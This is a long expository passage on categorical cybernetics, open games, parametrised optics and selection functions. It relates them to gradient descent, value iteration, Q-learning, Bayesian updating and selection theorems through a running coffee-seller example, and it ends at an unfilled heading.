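In larger open games, the players are harder to identify. Ghani, Hedges and colleagues compare the prisoner's dilemma with a game in which one player picks a number from 1 to 4 and receives that amount. Each game has four strategy profiles, one of which is the best response to all four. In the prisoner's dilemma it is both players defecting, and in the other game it is picking 4. Since they treat games with matching parts as equal, the two games are the same open game. They regard this as a technical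 side effect that a finer version of the theory avoids by calling such games equivalent but not equal. Even in that version, the four parts don't show how many players there are.

Open games draw a boundary between a game and its surroundings. *The game semantics of game theory* (2019) treats the open game as a system and the choice of surroundings as its environment. The system may contain one player, several, or none, and the payoff table is an example with none. The entrant is therefore part of the incumbent's surroundings until the two games are joined, after which both players are part of the same system.

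*Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency* (2021) argues that open games are harder to relate to the rest of game theory because they lack a notion of a player. It adds one by making strategies a separate input to the lens, called a parameter, and using selection functions to express the players' goals. It then translates the tree-shaped games of standard game theory into open games with the same equilibria.

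## Categorical cybernetics: separating the agent from what it controls

The parameters that *Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency* adds to open games belong to a wider theory called categorical cybernetics. Hedges coined the name in 2019, according to *A personal prospect of categorical cybernetics* (Capucci, 2023). *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics* (Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues, 2021) sets out the theory's basic mathematics. The paper studies processes that exchange information in both directions with their surroundings and with a controller, for example a game controlled by its players or a neural network controlled by the method that trains it.

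Older open games do not separate a decision from whoever makes it. *The algebra of predicting agents* (2018), for example, uses the word "agent" for the open game of a single decision, with the selection function built in. Hedges also noted that open games are unusual in having Nash equilibrium built in, since game theorists usually describe a game first and then choose how to analyse it.

### Optics

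An optic, the kind of two-way process behind Bayesian open games, saves a hidden memory on the way forward and reads it on the way back. Without chance, its two functions are

forward: X → Θ × A

backward: Θ × B → S

In the shop's database, the lens that corrects a customer's address uses the whole old record. An optic can make the same correction by saving only the name. Its forward function splits the record, saves the name and outputs the address, and its backward function combines the saved name with the corrected address.

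Saving the whole record would also work, and Capucci and colleagues count the two optics as equal. More generally, some functions convert one kind of memory into another, as "keep only the name" does. Applying such a function just before saving the memory gives the same optic as applying it just after reading the memory, because the difference never shows in X, A, B or S. With ordinary functions, every optic equals a lens because it can always save its whole input. The difference between optics and lenses therefore matters only when the forward step involves chance.

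### Ports for an agent

A parametrised optic has a further pair of ports:

forward: Σ × X → Θ × A

backward: Θ × B → V × S

Here Σ contains the parameters, the settings that an agent can choose, and V contains the feedback on them. In a game, Σ is the set of strategies and V the set of rewards. (Capucci and colleagues write Ω for strategies and an upside-down omega, which they pronounce "coméga", for rewards.)

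Drawn as a diagram, this is a box with wires on three sides. X enters and S leaves on the left, A leaves and B enters on the right, and Σ enters and V leaves at the top. Inside the box, a wire for Θ runs from the forward half to the backward half. Capucci and colleagues call the box the arena. It contains the rules for who observes what and how moves and payoffs travel. The agent sits above the box and acts on it only through the top wires.

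When two boxes are placed in a row, the right-hand wires of the first connect to the left-hand wires of the second. The top wires stay free, so the combined box has the top ports of both. A long game therefore has one pair of top ports for each decision, and the modeller can still choose which player makes each decision.

A modeller can also put an optic between the agent and the arena as an adapter. It converts the agent's choice into the strategies the arena uses, and the arena's rewards into the feedback the agent receives. Capucci and colleagues call this reparametrisation.

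### Closing the loop with a selection function

Nothing in a parametrised optic connects the reward that goes up to the strategy that comes down. Capucci and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out feedback, which is central to cybernetics, and each application has to supply it. In machine learning, a training rule such as gradient descent changes the parameters step by step. In game theory, they attach a selection function to the top ports:

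ε: (Σ → V) → P(Σ)

Suppose the coffee seller knows each morning whether the day will be dry or wet. A strategy chooses a place for each kind of weather, so she has 3 × 3 = 9 strategies. The arena applies her strategy to the weather and sends the takings up to her. Fixing the weather and the day's takings at each place connects all the side wires, which leaves a function from strategies to rewards. On a wet day, this function gives 15, 30 or 55 depending on whether the strategy puts the cart at the harbour, the market or the station.

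This function is a context, with strategies in place of actions and rewards in place of outcomes. Applying argmax to it therefore returns the three strategies that involve going to the station on wet days. The type (A→B)→P(A) appears again here, but it describes only the agent, and the rules that produce the context belong to the arena.

To recover an open game, one keeps the strategies and the play and coplay functions. The equilibria for each observation and context are the strategies that ε selects. With several agents, these are the selection equilibria, which come from combining the agents' selection functions into what Capucci and colleagues call the Nash product.

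An open game does not determine the arena and agent that produced it. Suppose a seller maximises her takings, which one arena gives in pounds and another in pence. The agent receives different numbers, but the strategies, moves and equilibria are the same, so the open game is the same. Open games leave the players' rewards implicit, whereas the newer construction makes them a separate part.

### One agent or two

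In the two robots' prisoner's dilemma, the arena has two pairs of top ports. If two separate maximisers sit above it, both robots defect, as before. The drawing has no wire between the two agents because they cannot communicate.

A single agent can also make both choices and maximise the total payoff. To model this, the modeller adds an adapter that leaves the choices unchanged and sums the two payoffs. The totals are 6 if both robots cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does, so the agent has both cooperate. If a lone defector got 7, the agent would instead make exactly one robot defect.

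Capucci and colleagues point out that the adapter can belong to either the arena or the agent. If it belongs to the arena, the game returns a single total payoff and the agent is an ordinary maximiser. If it belongs to the agent, the game is the original prisoner's dilemma and the agent has a new selection function on pairs of choices. The two descriptions are different models with the same solution.

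### A driver who cannot tell two junctions apart

One agent's choices can be tied together more tightly, as in a version of the absent-minded driver puzzle. A driver's route has two junctions that look identical. Turning at the first takes him to a hotel, worth 2. Turning at the second takes him home, worth 4. Driving straight past both takes him to a worse hotel, worth 1.

The arena has a pair of top ports at each junction. It allows three arrangements of agents:

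- Two drivers share the journey, one deciding at each junction, and both want the same payoff.
- One driver makes both decisions and knows which junction he is at.
- One driver makes both decisions but cannot tell the junctions apart, so he has to make the same move at both.

For the third arrangement, *Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency* supplies an adapter called "clone", which copies a single move to both junctions and passes the payoff back up unchanged.

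| Plan (first junction, second junction) | Payoff | Two drivers accept | One driver who can tell accepts | One driver who cannot tell accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| turn, turn | 2 | no | no | yes |
| turn, straight | 2 | yes | no | not available |
| straight, turn | 4 | yes | yes | not available |
| straight, straight | 1 | no | no | no |

The two drivers can get stuck at the first hotel. If the second driver plans to go straight, the first driver does better by turning, after which the second driver's plan makes no difference. A single driver who can tell the junctions apart escapes by changing both moves at once. The driver who cannot tell them apart has only two plans, and the better one takes him to the first hotel.

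The modeller has to require the same move at both junctions before adding a selection function. If each junction had its own maximiser and the modeller imposed this requirement afterwards, neither remaining plan would satisfy both maximisers. With "turn, turn" the first would select "straight", and with "straight, straight" the second would select "turn". *Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency* therefore builds the whole arena first, then assigns its decisions to players, and adds the selection functions last. Arenas can be combined freely, but preferences over two separate choices do not determine a preference over the pair.

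What the adapter copies also matters. Suppose the driver may choose at random, and that his parameter is the probability s of going straight. Copying s to both junctions leaves him with a separate coin toss at each, so his average payoff is

2(1 − s) + 4s(1 − s) + s² = 2 + 2s − 3s².

This is highest at s = ⅓, where it is 2⅓. If the adapter instead copied the result of a single toss, he would always make the same move twice and could never average more than 2. Tying parameters together therefore makes two decisions follow the same rule, but the decisions can still differ.

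Capucci and colleagues use the same technique for neural networks. Two copies of a network can share one set of weights, which engineers call weight tying, and they then count as a single player in the mathematics.

### Sending back whole payoff functions

When both robots cooperate, the arena's backward pass gives each a payoff of 3. Neither robot can tell from this payoff what it would have earned by defecting. To find out, the modeller has to reduce the whole arena to a function from strategies to rewards and give it as input to the selection functions, which are not part of the process.

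Capucci (2023), in *Diegetic Representation of Feedback in Open Games*, regards this as a serious flaw. In the study of narrative, "diegetic" describes what exists inside the story, such as dialogue but not a voiceover. In open games, moves and payoffs are diegetic, but the comparison that makes a profile an equilibrium is not. He adds that open games with agency have no agents under the definition he and his colleagues had given, because an agent was supposed to be a process connected to the top ports and a selection function was only a label on them. They had acknowledged in a footnote to the 2021 paper that its drawings were informal on this point.

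His solution is to let the backward pass carry whole payoff functions. Let V now be a fixed set of payoffs, such as lists with a number for each player. Feedback on a move is then a function u: A → V, which gives the payoff of every move that could have been made. Suppose the current strategy is σ and the current observation is x. The arena turns u into two new functions:

for the player: σ′ ↦ u(play(σ′, x))

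for earlier players: x′ ↦ u(play(σ, x′))

The player sees what each of her strategies would have led to, given the observation. Earlier players see the outcome that would have followed from each observation they might have caused, given her strategy. The modeller no longer has to supply coplay, because it follows from play. Capucci considers this an improvement because in practice coplay usually either passed payoffs along unchanged or discarded them, which made it hard to say what the backward pass was for.

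The player becomes a lens on the top ports. Its forward function passes the current strategy down. Its backward function takes the current strategy and the payoff function, and returns the set of strategies the player would accept in its place. Connecting the arena and the players makes the whole game a function from profiles to sets of profiles. If both robots cooperate, each receives the function "cooperate gives 3, defect gives 5" and returns "defect". The game also returns "both defect" for every other profile. Capucci proves that a profile is a Nash equilibrium exactly when it belongs to the set the game returns for it.

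The game now describes a process that could unfold over time if the players keep replacing their strategies with acceptable ones. In matching pennies, starting from heads and heads, the players move to heads and tails, then tails and tails, then tails and heads, and back to heads and heads. Garrabrant's loop of two agents, which was a contradiction when everything happened at once, becomes a cycle that never settles.

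Capucci's players can also have goals that depend on what they are doing now. Suppose the coffee seller leaves her place only if another would bring in at least £20 more. On an ordinary weekday she moves from the harbour (£40) to the market (£70), but from the station (£55) she stays put. Both the market and the station are therefore stable for her. The context is the same wherever she starts, so a function of type (A→B)→P(A), which takes only the context as input, cannot represent how she reacts from each place.

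The new feedback also shows how teams differ from rivals. If the two robots form a team, they receive one function that gives the payoffs of all four pairs of choices, so they can consider changing both choices at once, whereas rivals each receive a function of their own choice, with the other's held fixed. Capucci calls the map that splits the joint function into these separate ones the "Nashator". It can split any team, but there is no standard way to form one, because the members must agree on how to share their winnings. Adding up the payoffs settled that question in the prisoner's dilemma with one agent.

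With this repair, every part of a game must use the same set V, and each player receives everyone's payoffs. Capucci concedes that a fixed V defeats the purpose of building games from parts, and says that a better version of the theory lets it vary.

The theory is also difficult to apply to real agents. The coffee seller receives £70 at the end of the day, not a table of what she would have taken elsewhere. If she has such a table, she worked it out from her beliefs. Capucci's model includes the comparison in the game's dynamics but does not show how a player would get it. Demski and Garrabrant's objection to using argmax for an agent inside its world also applies to this feedback.

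### Other things to put on the top ports

A selection function is only one kind of controller. *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics* (Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto, 2024) presents a general version called weighted parametrisation, in which each parameter has a label. It requires one rule for carrying labels through adapters and another for combining the labels of two parameters, as the Nash product does for selection functions. *Para as a wreath product* (Capucci and Myers) describes the same structure in control-engineering terms, as a plant (the thing under control) coupled to a controller. Its examples of control systems include selection functions and, for smooth systems, the maps that turn a gradient into a direction of change.

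*A Category Theoretic Approach to Approximate Game Theory* (2025) orders selection functions by what they accept. One selection function is contained in another if, in every context, the second accepts everything the first does. For example, a maximising coffee seller is contained in one who accepts any place within £5 of the best, so the second seller is less demanding in a precise sense. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) describes categorical cybernetics as a rapidly developing programme and category theory as, in principle, the natural home for the paper's results, but it presents them in elementary terms so that researchers in control and reinforcement learning can follow them.

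*Fibre optics* (Braithwaite, Capucci and colleagues, 2021) extends optics by combining them with a kind of lens in which the type of feedback can depend on what happened. This allows the surroundings to choose which of several processes will run. The paper also proposes a version that distinguishes optics by the memory they use, even when the difference has no observable effect. Capucci and colleagues interpret this memory as an agent's private state. Under the usual definition, an agent that remembers a customer's whole record is the same as one that remembers only the name, if the rest of the record makes no observable difference.

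An optic runs forward once and back once, which is enough to find equilibria. The CyberCat Institute, a research group, notes that almost every application beyond game theory also needs a way to repeat the process.

### Is agency a property of the model?

Capucci and colleagues remark in a footnote that agency is a property of the model of a system, not of the system itself. Their reason is that a parametrised process of type Σ × X → A is an ordinary function with two inputs. Calling Σ the agent's parameter and X the input from the surroundings changes where the wires go in the diagram, but not the function.

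For example, the coffee seller's takings are a function of the place and the weather, which consists of six numbers if there are three places and two kinds of weather. A modeller can draw the place as a wire from above and the weather as a wire from the left, which makes the seller the agent. She can also draw the weather as the wire from above and attach a selection function that accepts every kind of weather. The weather is then formally an agent that is indifferent between its choices. The six numbers give no reason to prefer either drawing.

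If the remark is right, checking whether a system fits the framework cannot identify agents, because almost anything with two inputs will fit. Describing a cell, a company or a neural network as a parametrised optic with a selection function on top therefore does not show that it is an agent. The description must still specify what the agent sets, what feedback it receives and which settings it accepts, which makes it specific enough to be wrong.

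That last point is also the main objection to the remark. The mathematical argument shows that agency cannot be detected in this notation, but a difference may exist even if a notation cannot express it. For example, the equation relating the temperature and pressure of a gas in a sealed tank can be written with either as the input, but lighting a burner under the tank raises the pressure whichever form is used.

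Experiments can often show which of two drawings is correct. The three arrangements of drivers have the same arena but accept different plans. If a driver went straight at the first junction and turned at the second every evening for a year, that would be good evidence that he could tell the junctions apart. It would then be false to describe him as one agent who cannot distinguish them, however well that description fits the formalism.

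Changing the arena can also show whether an adapter belongs to the arena or to the agent. When one agent controls both robots in the prisoner's dilemma, the step that adds their winnings could be in the rules, as a shared bank account, or in the agent, as a concern for the total. Both models predict the same choices in that game, but their predictions differ if the winnings go into separate accounts. An agent that only maximises the balance of the first robot's account will make that robot defect and the other cooperate, which gives the first robot 5. An agent that cares about the total will still have both cooperate. The agent is whatever stays the same when the rules change, and whether anything does is a fact about the system.

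Kenton and colleagues' experiments with the mouse and the cheese rest on the same idea and would separate the seller from the weather. If someone moved the best takings from the market to the harbour, the seller would move her cart, but the weather would not change.

These tests do not completely refute the remark, because the modeller has to choose the variables before applying them. A modeller who describes the seller by her position can test whether it responds to takings, but one who describes the same street as a collection of molecules has no variable for position or takings, and so has nothing to test. A system can also pass the test in some arenas and fail it in others. For example, a seller might follow the takings in her own town but stop doing so in an unfamiliar one. Whether she counts as an agent then depends on which arenas the modeller cares about.

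A more defensible version of the remark is that agency is relative to a choice of variables and a range of possible changes. Once those are fixed, whether something is an agent depends on the system. This partly supports both Wentworth and Steiner in their dispute over whether people discover an agent's type signature or choose it. The modeller chooses the questions, but if a system has the same selection function across many arenas, some answers will work much better than others.

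## Learning, control and inference as feedback on parameters

The controller of a parametrised optic can be a selection function or a rule for updating a parameter, such as a neural network's weights, a plan or a belief. These rules differ in how much information the feedback gives about other possible values of the parameter.

### Gradient descent

Suppose the coffee seller predicts the harbour's takings by multiplying the number of ferries due by a weight w, in pounds per ferry. With w = 10 and two ferries, she predicts £20, but she takes £30. She measures the error as half the squared difference, which is 50.

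She works backwards to correct w. The slope of the error with respect to the prediction is 20 − 30 = −10. Raising w by 1 raises the prediction by 2, so the slope of the error with respect to w is 2 × (−10) = −20. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of this slope from w. With a multiplier, or learning rate, of 0.1, w becomes 12 and the prediction for two ferries rises to £24.

The backward pass also gives the slope with respect to the input, 10 × (−10) = −100. If the number of ferries came from an earlier model, say one based on the weather, that model would receive −100 as feedback on its output. Cruttwell, Gavranović and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning with Parametric Lenses*, write any such model as a lens with parameters:

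forward: Σ × X → A

backward: Σ × X × A′ → Σ′ × X′

Here Σ contains the weights, X the inputs and A the predictions, and the primed sets contain gradients. Composing two of these lenses gives the gradients of the combined model by the chain rule.

The loss function and the learning rate are lenses too. So is the optimiser, which sits above the model and updates its weights. Its forward half passes the weights down to the model, and its backward half combines them with the slopes and returns new weights. In the simplest case the forward half leaves the weights unchanged, but in a variant called Nesterov momentum it first shifts them in the direction of recent changes, so the model computes its slopes at a point slightly ahead.

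The same parts can also be connected so that the weights stay fixed and the slopes change the input. This is called "deep dreaming", and it can, for example, alter an image so that the network is more likely to classify it as a dog. Cruttwell and colleagues also built a Python library from these lenses. A network built with it to recognise handwritten digits matched the accuracy of an equivalent one in Keras, a standard deep-learning library.

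### Value iteration

In control problems, an action affects what the agent can do later. Suppose the seller's coffee machine is either clean or clogged with limescale each morning, and she can sell all day or descale it.

| Machine today | Action | Takings today | Machine tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | sell | 70 | clogged |
| clean | descale | 50 | clean |
| clogged | sell | 20 | clogged |
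| clogged | descale | 0 | clean |

She values each pound earned tomorrow at half a pound today, so the discount factor β is ½. A policy π gives an action for each state of the machine. For each state, a value function v estimates the total discounted takings from that day on.

Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto (2022), in *Value Iteration is Optic Composition*, turn one day under a policy into an optic. Let f(x, a) be tomorrow's state and U(x, a) today's takings. The two passes are

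forward: x ↦ tomorrow's state f(x, π(x)), with (x, π(x)) kept in memory

backward: (x, a), r ↦ U(x, a) + βr

where r is the value of everything after today. The value function is a function from states to numbers, so it can serve as the context on the right of this optic. Joining the two gives a new function from states to numbers:

v′(x) = U(x, π(x)) + βv(f(x, π(x))).

This is the Bellman update, the basic step of dynamic programming methods. For example, suppose her policy is always to sell, and v is 70 for a clean machine and 20 for a clogged one. Starting from a clean machine, the forward pass stores "clean, sell" and outputs "clogged". The value function returns 20, and the backward pass returns 70 + ½ × 20 = 80. Starting from a clogged machine, the result is 20 + ½ × 20 = 30. Another copy of the optic gives 85 and 35, and with further copies the values approach 90 and 40, the true values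 of always selling.

To find the best policy, value iteration chooses a new policy before each update. In each state, this policy takes the action with the highest U(x, a) + βv(f(x, a)).

| Step | Clean: sell | Clean: descale | Clogged: sell | Clogged: descale | New values (clean, clogged) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 50 | 20 | 0 | 70, 20 |
| 2 | 80 | 85 | 30 | 35 | 85, 35 |
| 3 | 87.5 | 92.5 | 37.5 | 42.5 | 92.5, 42.5 |

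The values approach 100 and 50, and from the second step on, the best policy is always to descale. The starting values of zero don't matter, because value iteration converges to the optimal values from any starting point, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes.

The step that chooses the policy is a selection function. In each state, its context is the map from actions to U(x, a) + βv(f(x, a)), and argmax returns an action. In their later paper on reinforcement learning, Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto show that this step does not come from an optic in the way the Bellman update does. Roughly, the optic looks up v only at the state it reaches, while argmax has to compare the states that all the actions would reach.

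### Learning from one day at a time

Dynamic programming requires the whole table of takings and next states, whereas a reinforcement learning agent has to find these out by acting. One common method keeps a table Q with an estimated value for each state and action. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto describe the learner as another lens. Its forward half turns Q into a policy, and its backward half turns what happened into a target for one entry of Q. An update rule then moves that entry towards the target.

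Suppose the seller's entries are 60 for selling with a clean machine, 20 for selling with a clogged one, and 30 for descaling a clogged one. She sells with a clean machine, takes £70, and finds the machine clogged the next morning. Q-learning uses the better of the next day's entries, so its target is 70 + ½ × 30 = 85. A related method, SARSA, uses the entry for whatever she actually does next. If she sells again, its target is 70 + ½ × 20 = 80. Moving the original entry halfway to the target gives 72.5 under Q-learning and 70 under SARSA.

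In Capucci's model, players receive a complete payoff function, and the model doesn't show where it comes from. A player can build one entry by entry as a Q-table. But a day of selling changes only the entry for selling, so the seller learns nothing about descaling. Many methods that learn this way therefore choose a random action some of the time.

### Bayesian updating

Bayesian inference also has a forward and a backward direction, which *Compositional Active Inference I* (Smithe, 2021) represents with a Bayesian lens. The forward half gives a probability distribution over effects for each cause. The backward half takes an observed effect and a prior distribution over causes, and returns the revised distribution given by Bayes' rule.

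Suppose the seller thinks dry and wet weather equally likely. The ferries run with probability 0.9 in dry weather and 0.3 in wet weather. The harbour is busy with probability 0.8 if they run and 0.3 if they don't. This gives two lenses, one from weather to ferries and one from ferries to crowds. The first gives a probability of 0.6 that the ferries run, which becomes the prior for the second.

Now she hears that the harbour is busy. The second lens raises the probability that the ferries are running to 0.8. The first lens gives a probability of dry weather of 0.75 if they are running and 0.125 if they are not. Averaging these gives

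0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.125 = 0.625.

The harbour is busy with probability 0.75 in dry weather and 0.45 in wet weather, and applying Bayes' rule directly to weather and crowds gives the same answer. Smithe proves that this agreement holds in general, except for observations that have probability zero under the model. A system with many layers, such as the visual part of the brain, could therefore revise its beliefs one layer at a time.

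Applying the same update twice through a database lens, such as correcting a customer's address, usually has the same effect as applying it once. This is not true of Bayesian lenses. If the seller counts the same report of a busy harbour twice, her probability of dry weather rises again, to about 0.74.

Exact updating is often too costly, because it requires averaging over every possible cause. Smithe therefore defines a statistical game, which is a Bayesian lens with a function that scores it in each context. Here a context consists of a prior and a rule for how the environment responds to the lens's predictions. One such score is the free energy of an approximate belief q about the causes of an observation y:

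free energy = (average of −log p(y | x) when x is drawn from q) + (divergence of q from the prior).

The divergence measures how much two distributions differ. Free energy is lowest when q is the exact Bayesian answer. With natural logarithms, if the seller ignores the busy harbour and keeps her prior, her free energy is about 0.543. With the correct probability of 0.625, it is 0.511, the lowest possible with this model. A statistical game scores beliefs but does not include a procedure for improving them. Smithe (2022), in *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Account of the Bayesian Brain*, adds one based on predictive coding, a theory of how the brain processes its senses. The parameter is now the system's current estimate of the cause. The estimate produces a prediction, and a gradient step on the free energy then updates the estimate using the prediction error, weighted by the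 prediction's precision. For example, if the seller expects £50, observes £70 and considers both equally reliable, her estimate moves gradually from 50 to 60. Smithe proves that joining these systems gives the same result as building the whole system at once, provided that the approximate beliefs ignore correlations between variables.

Active inference, the theory that Smithe aims to formalise, holds that perception and action both reduce free energy. A seller who expects £70 and takes £40 can lower her expectations or move her cart. Smithe's results cover only the first response, perception, so his compositional version of the theory does not yet contain a theorem about how agents choose actions. He left action to later work, and the thesis's chapter on future directions includes a section called "What is the type of a plan?"

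### Local and global feedback

The four procedures can now be set side by side.

| Procedure | Parameter | What goes forward | What comes back | What updates the parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | weights | a prediction | the slope of the error at the current weights | a small step against the slope |
| Value iteration | policy | tomorrow's state | today's takings plus the discounted value of later days | argmax over all actions |
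| Q-learning | table of estimates | a policy | the takings and next state after one action | a partial move of one entry towards its target |
| Predictive coding | estimate of a cause | a predicted observation | a weighted prediction error | a gradient step on the free energy |

A selection function receives the whole map from actions to outcomes. A gradient step receives only the map's slope at one point. The function

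f(x) = −(x² − 4)² + x

shows what difference this makes. It has two peaks, a lower one at about x = −1.97, where f is −1.98, and a higher one at about x = 2.03, where f is 2.02. Its slope is −4x(x² − 4) + 1, which is −11 at x = −1.

Gradient ascent moves up the slope. Starting at −1 and moving by 0.01 times the slope each time, it goes to −1.11, −1.22 and −1.34, and finally settles on the lower peak, whereas argmax returns 2.03, the position of the higher peak. Raising the higher peak by a million would not change this path, because the slopes along it would stay the same. The result also depends on the starting point. With small enough steps, gradient ascent reaches the higher peak from any point to the right of about −0.06.

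### Is a gradient learner an agent of type (A→B)→A?

With a fixed starting point, step size and stopping rule, the learning process has the type (A→B)→A. It takes a function such as f and returns a point, at least for smooth functions on which it converges. Garrabrant's comparison between gradient descent and this type is therefore accurate for the process as a whole. The designer has to choose the starting point, because the type doesn't supply it.

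The learning process does not maximise any utility on outcomes, whether f's own values or another. The mirror image of f, which sends x to f(−x), has the same reachable outcomes, but its slope at −1 is −13, and gradient ascent from −1 climbs to the higher peak, at −2.03. The process obtains 2.02 on the mirror image and −1.98 on f, so it is not context-independent. It isn't closed either, because it returns one point and excludes others with the same value.

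A single step uses even less of the context, only its slope at the current point. It is better described as a function that takes a point and a slope and returns a new point.

The learned system is a different object, a function X → A from observations to actions, with fixed weights. It does not take the error function used to train it as an input, which fits Kenton and colleagues' conclusion that the training process is usually an agent and the trained policy usually is not.

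Two kinds of trained system complicate that answer. One is the deep Q-network, in which a neural network takes an observation and outputs an estimated value for every action, which is a function A → ℝ. Argmax then picks an action, so it has the type (A → ℝ) → A. But its input is the network's estimates rather than the true values, so it is a selection function only on the subjective reading.

Other systems, trained by policy-gradient methods, output action probabilities directly, so argmax has no values to compare. The network may still compare outcomes internally, but the notation would not show this because it treats the network as an arbitrary function. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto point out that a deep Q-network also counts as a policy-gradient method if its values are converted into probabilities. Whether argmax appears in the diagram therefore depends partly on where the modeller draws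 the line between the network and the rule for acting.

The other complication comes from the observations. Suppose a network receives the day's takings at the harbour, market and station as three numbers and returns one of those places. The three numbers are a context of type A → ℝ, so the trained network has type (A→ℝ)→A even with its weights fixed. If it has learned to pick the place with the highest takings on any day, it responds to changes in what its actions lead to. In general, a trained system can be a selection function in the full sense only if its observations contain enough information about the context.

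### What the common form proves

The strongest results from the common form are about composing parts. The chain rule, Smithe's theorem about Bayesian updating and the Bellman update over several days all let us work backwards through a chain one link at a time. According to *Towards a Categorical Foundation of Deep Learning* (2024), this works for neural networks because differentiation preserves the composition of functions.

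Cruttwell and colleagues also apply the gradient-learning lens to Boolean circuits, which use only 0 and 1 and have no slopes in the ordinary sense, and get a usable learning rule. For example, a circuit might output 1 only when its weight and its input are both 1. If the weight is 0, the input is 1 and the correct output is 1, the same formulas produce an error of 1, and the update flips the weight to 1. If the input is 0, the weight couldn't have affected the output, and the update leaves it unchanged.

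The shared form does not determine whether these procedures converge, or to what. Value iteration converges because each update multiplies the distance between any two value functions by at most β, which is less than 1. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto note that this would follow from the optic description if suitable distances between optics could be defined, but they do not know whether that is possible. The optic is also well formed with β = 2, although always descaling a clean machine would then give values of 50, 150, 350 and so on without limit.

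A theorem about one procedure also doesn't automatically hold for another, because the backward passes have different properties. In gradient descent, doubling the feedback doubles the change requested in the weights. In the Bellman update, doubling the value of later days from 20 to 40 raises the result only from 80 to 90, because today's takings stay the same. Bayesian updating needs a whole prior distribution, while the other two need only the current point. Even within gradient ascent, the lens doesn't determine the result. With the same lens for f as before, but starting from x = −1 with steps of 0.3 times the slope, x moves to −4.3, then past 70, and the sequence never settles.

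## Can these formalisms state what selection pressure produces?

Gradient descent keeps some settings of a network's weights and moves away from others. In the coffee town, the £50 fee forces some carts to close while others stay open. Both are selection in Wentworth's sense. A theorem about what such a process selects has four parts.

| Part | What it has to fix | In the coffee town |
|---|---|---|
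| environments | which contexts occur, how often, and how much of them a system can observe | an ordinary weekday, with takings of £40, £70 and £55 that every seller knows |
| score | the number each system earns | takings minus £50 |
| process | how scores determine which systems last | sellers who lose money close |
| conclusion | what the remaining systems have in common | none of them goes to the harbour |

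The selection process needs its own row because it can change which sellers remain even when the takings are the same. If the council licensed only the highest earners, for example, only the sellers who go to the market would remain. In his review of *Selection Theorems*, DragonGod proposed treating two processes as identical if they select for the same objective with equal strength from the same candidates. These three properties don't always determine the outcome, since the peak that gradient ascent reaches can depend on where it starts.

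A conclusion about what selection pressure produces can concern a system's behaviour, meaning what it does in each context, or its internal structure. Two sellers may put their carts in the same places all year, even if one compares three figures every morning and the other follows written instructions. Wentworth lists as an open question whether agent-like behaviour implies an agent-like internal architecture.

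### A toy theorem

We can return to the smallest case, with actions left and right and outcomes 0 and 1. We assume that its four contexts are equally likely, that a system sees the context before it acts, and that its score is its average outcome. Selection starts with all 16 functions of type (A→B)→A and keeps only those with the highest score.

The theorem is that the process keeps exactly the four functions that choose an action leading to 1 whenever there is one. To prove it, note that every system gets 0 when both actions lead to 0, and 1 when both lead to 1. In each of the other two contexts, a system gets 1 if it picks the action that leads to 1, and 0 otherwise. Its score is therefore (1 + c)/4, where c is the number of these two contexts in which it picks that action.

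| Systems | Number of functions | c | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| maximisers | 4 | 2 | 3/4 |
| constant systems, and six others | 8 | 1 | 1/2 |
| minimisers | 4 | 0 | 1/4 |

The same proof covers any finite number of actions, numerical outcomes and contexts, provided that every context has a positive probability. No system can get more than max(p) in a context p, so a system that gets less in even one context has a lower average than one that always gets max(p). The survivors are therefore the selection functions that attain max, and they may break ties in any way.

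Weaker selection gives the same result more slowly. If each system leaves copies in proportion to its score, the ratio of constant systems to maximisers falls by a third in each generation. If the two start in equal numbers, there are about 58 maximisers for every constant system after ten generations. Copying cannot create a maximiser, so at least one must be there at the start.

### Removing the premises

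If systems cannot observe the context, they can only always go left, always go right or choose at random. Each of these averages 1/2, so the constant systems tie with the random ones.

Seeing a little of the context can be enough. A system that sees only where left leads can go left if that is 1 and right otherwise. It averages 3/4, because it behaves like a maximiser in every context, although it never looks at half of the table. (This works only with two outcomes. If there were a third outcome worth 2, seeing a 1 on the left would not settle whether right was better.)

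The theorem also fails to single out maximisers if some contexts never occur. Suppose that left is never the only action that leads to 1, and that the other three contexts are equally likely. Always going right then scores 2/3, the same as a maximiser, and eight functions survive. If the missing context occurs later, four of the eight go right and score 0, and their past behaviour would not have revealed this.

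A different score favors different systems. Suppose the actions are 0 and 1, and a system scores 1 when its action equals the outcome, like the pundit who wants to be right. The fixed-point selector scores 1 in every context except the one where action 0 leads to outcome 1 and action 1 leads to outcome 0, so it averages 3/4. A system that prefers outcome 1 and tosses a coin when both actions lead to the same outcome averages only 1/2, as does one that always chooses 0.

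The proof also works if the score is any number s(a, p) that depends on the action and the whole context, instead of being the outcome. The survivors are then the systems that choose an action with the highest s in every context that occurs. The diner survives under a score that rewards ordering the second most expensive wine. Every selection function survives under some score, just as every selection function maximises some utility on whole contexts. Selection favours maximisers of the score, and showing that the score depends only on outcomes requires a separate fact about the environment.

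When the score depends on rivals, there may be no single winner. Suppose that each town has two coffee sellers, drawn at random from a large population, and that sellers at the same place share its takings equally. Some always go where the table shows the most, the market at £70, and others take the second-best place, the station at £55. If a proportion x of the population goes to the market, the average takings are

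market: 70 − 35x

station: 27.5 + 27.5x

The two payoffs are equal when x = 0.68. The station pays better above that proportion and the market pays better below it, so selection pushes the population towards a mixture in which 32 per cent of sellers take the second-best place. Seeing the rival's choice first would help, but two sellers who choose simultaneously cannot both do that.

Finally, we can drop the premise that behaviour reveals structure. One system might look up where each action leads, compare the results and act. Another might store the right action for each of the four contexts. Both score the same in every environment of this kind, so selection on the score cannot favour either.

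Size can distinguish the list from the comparison. With ten actions and ten outcomes there are 10¹⁰ contexts, so the list has ten billion entries, whereas the comparison needs only ten look-ups. A process that penalises memory use, or that tests systems on contexts absent from their training, would favour the comparison, but this requires an extra premise about penalties or tests. In the two-action case, a penalty on look-ups would favour the system that checks only where left leads.

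### Theorems about the choice rule

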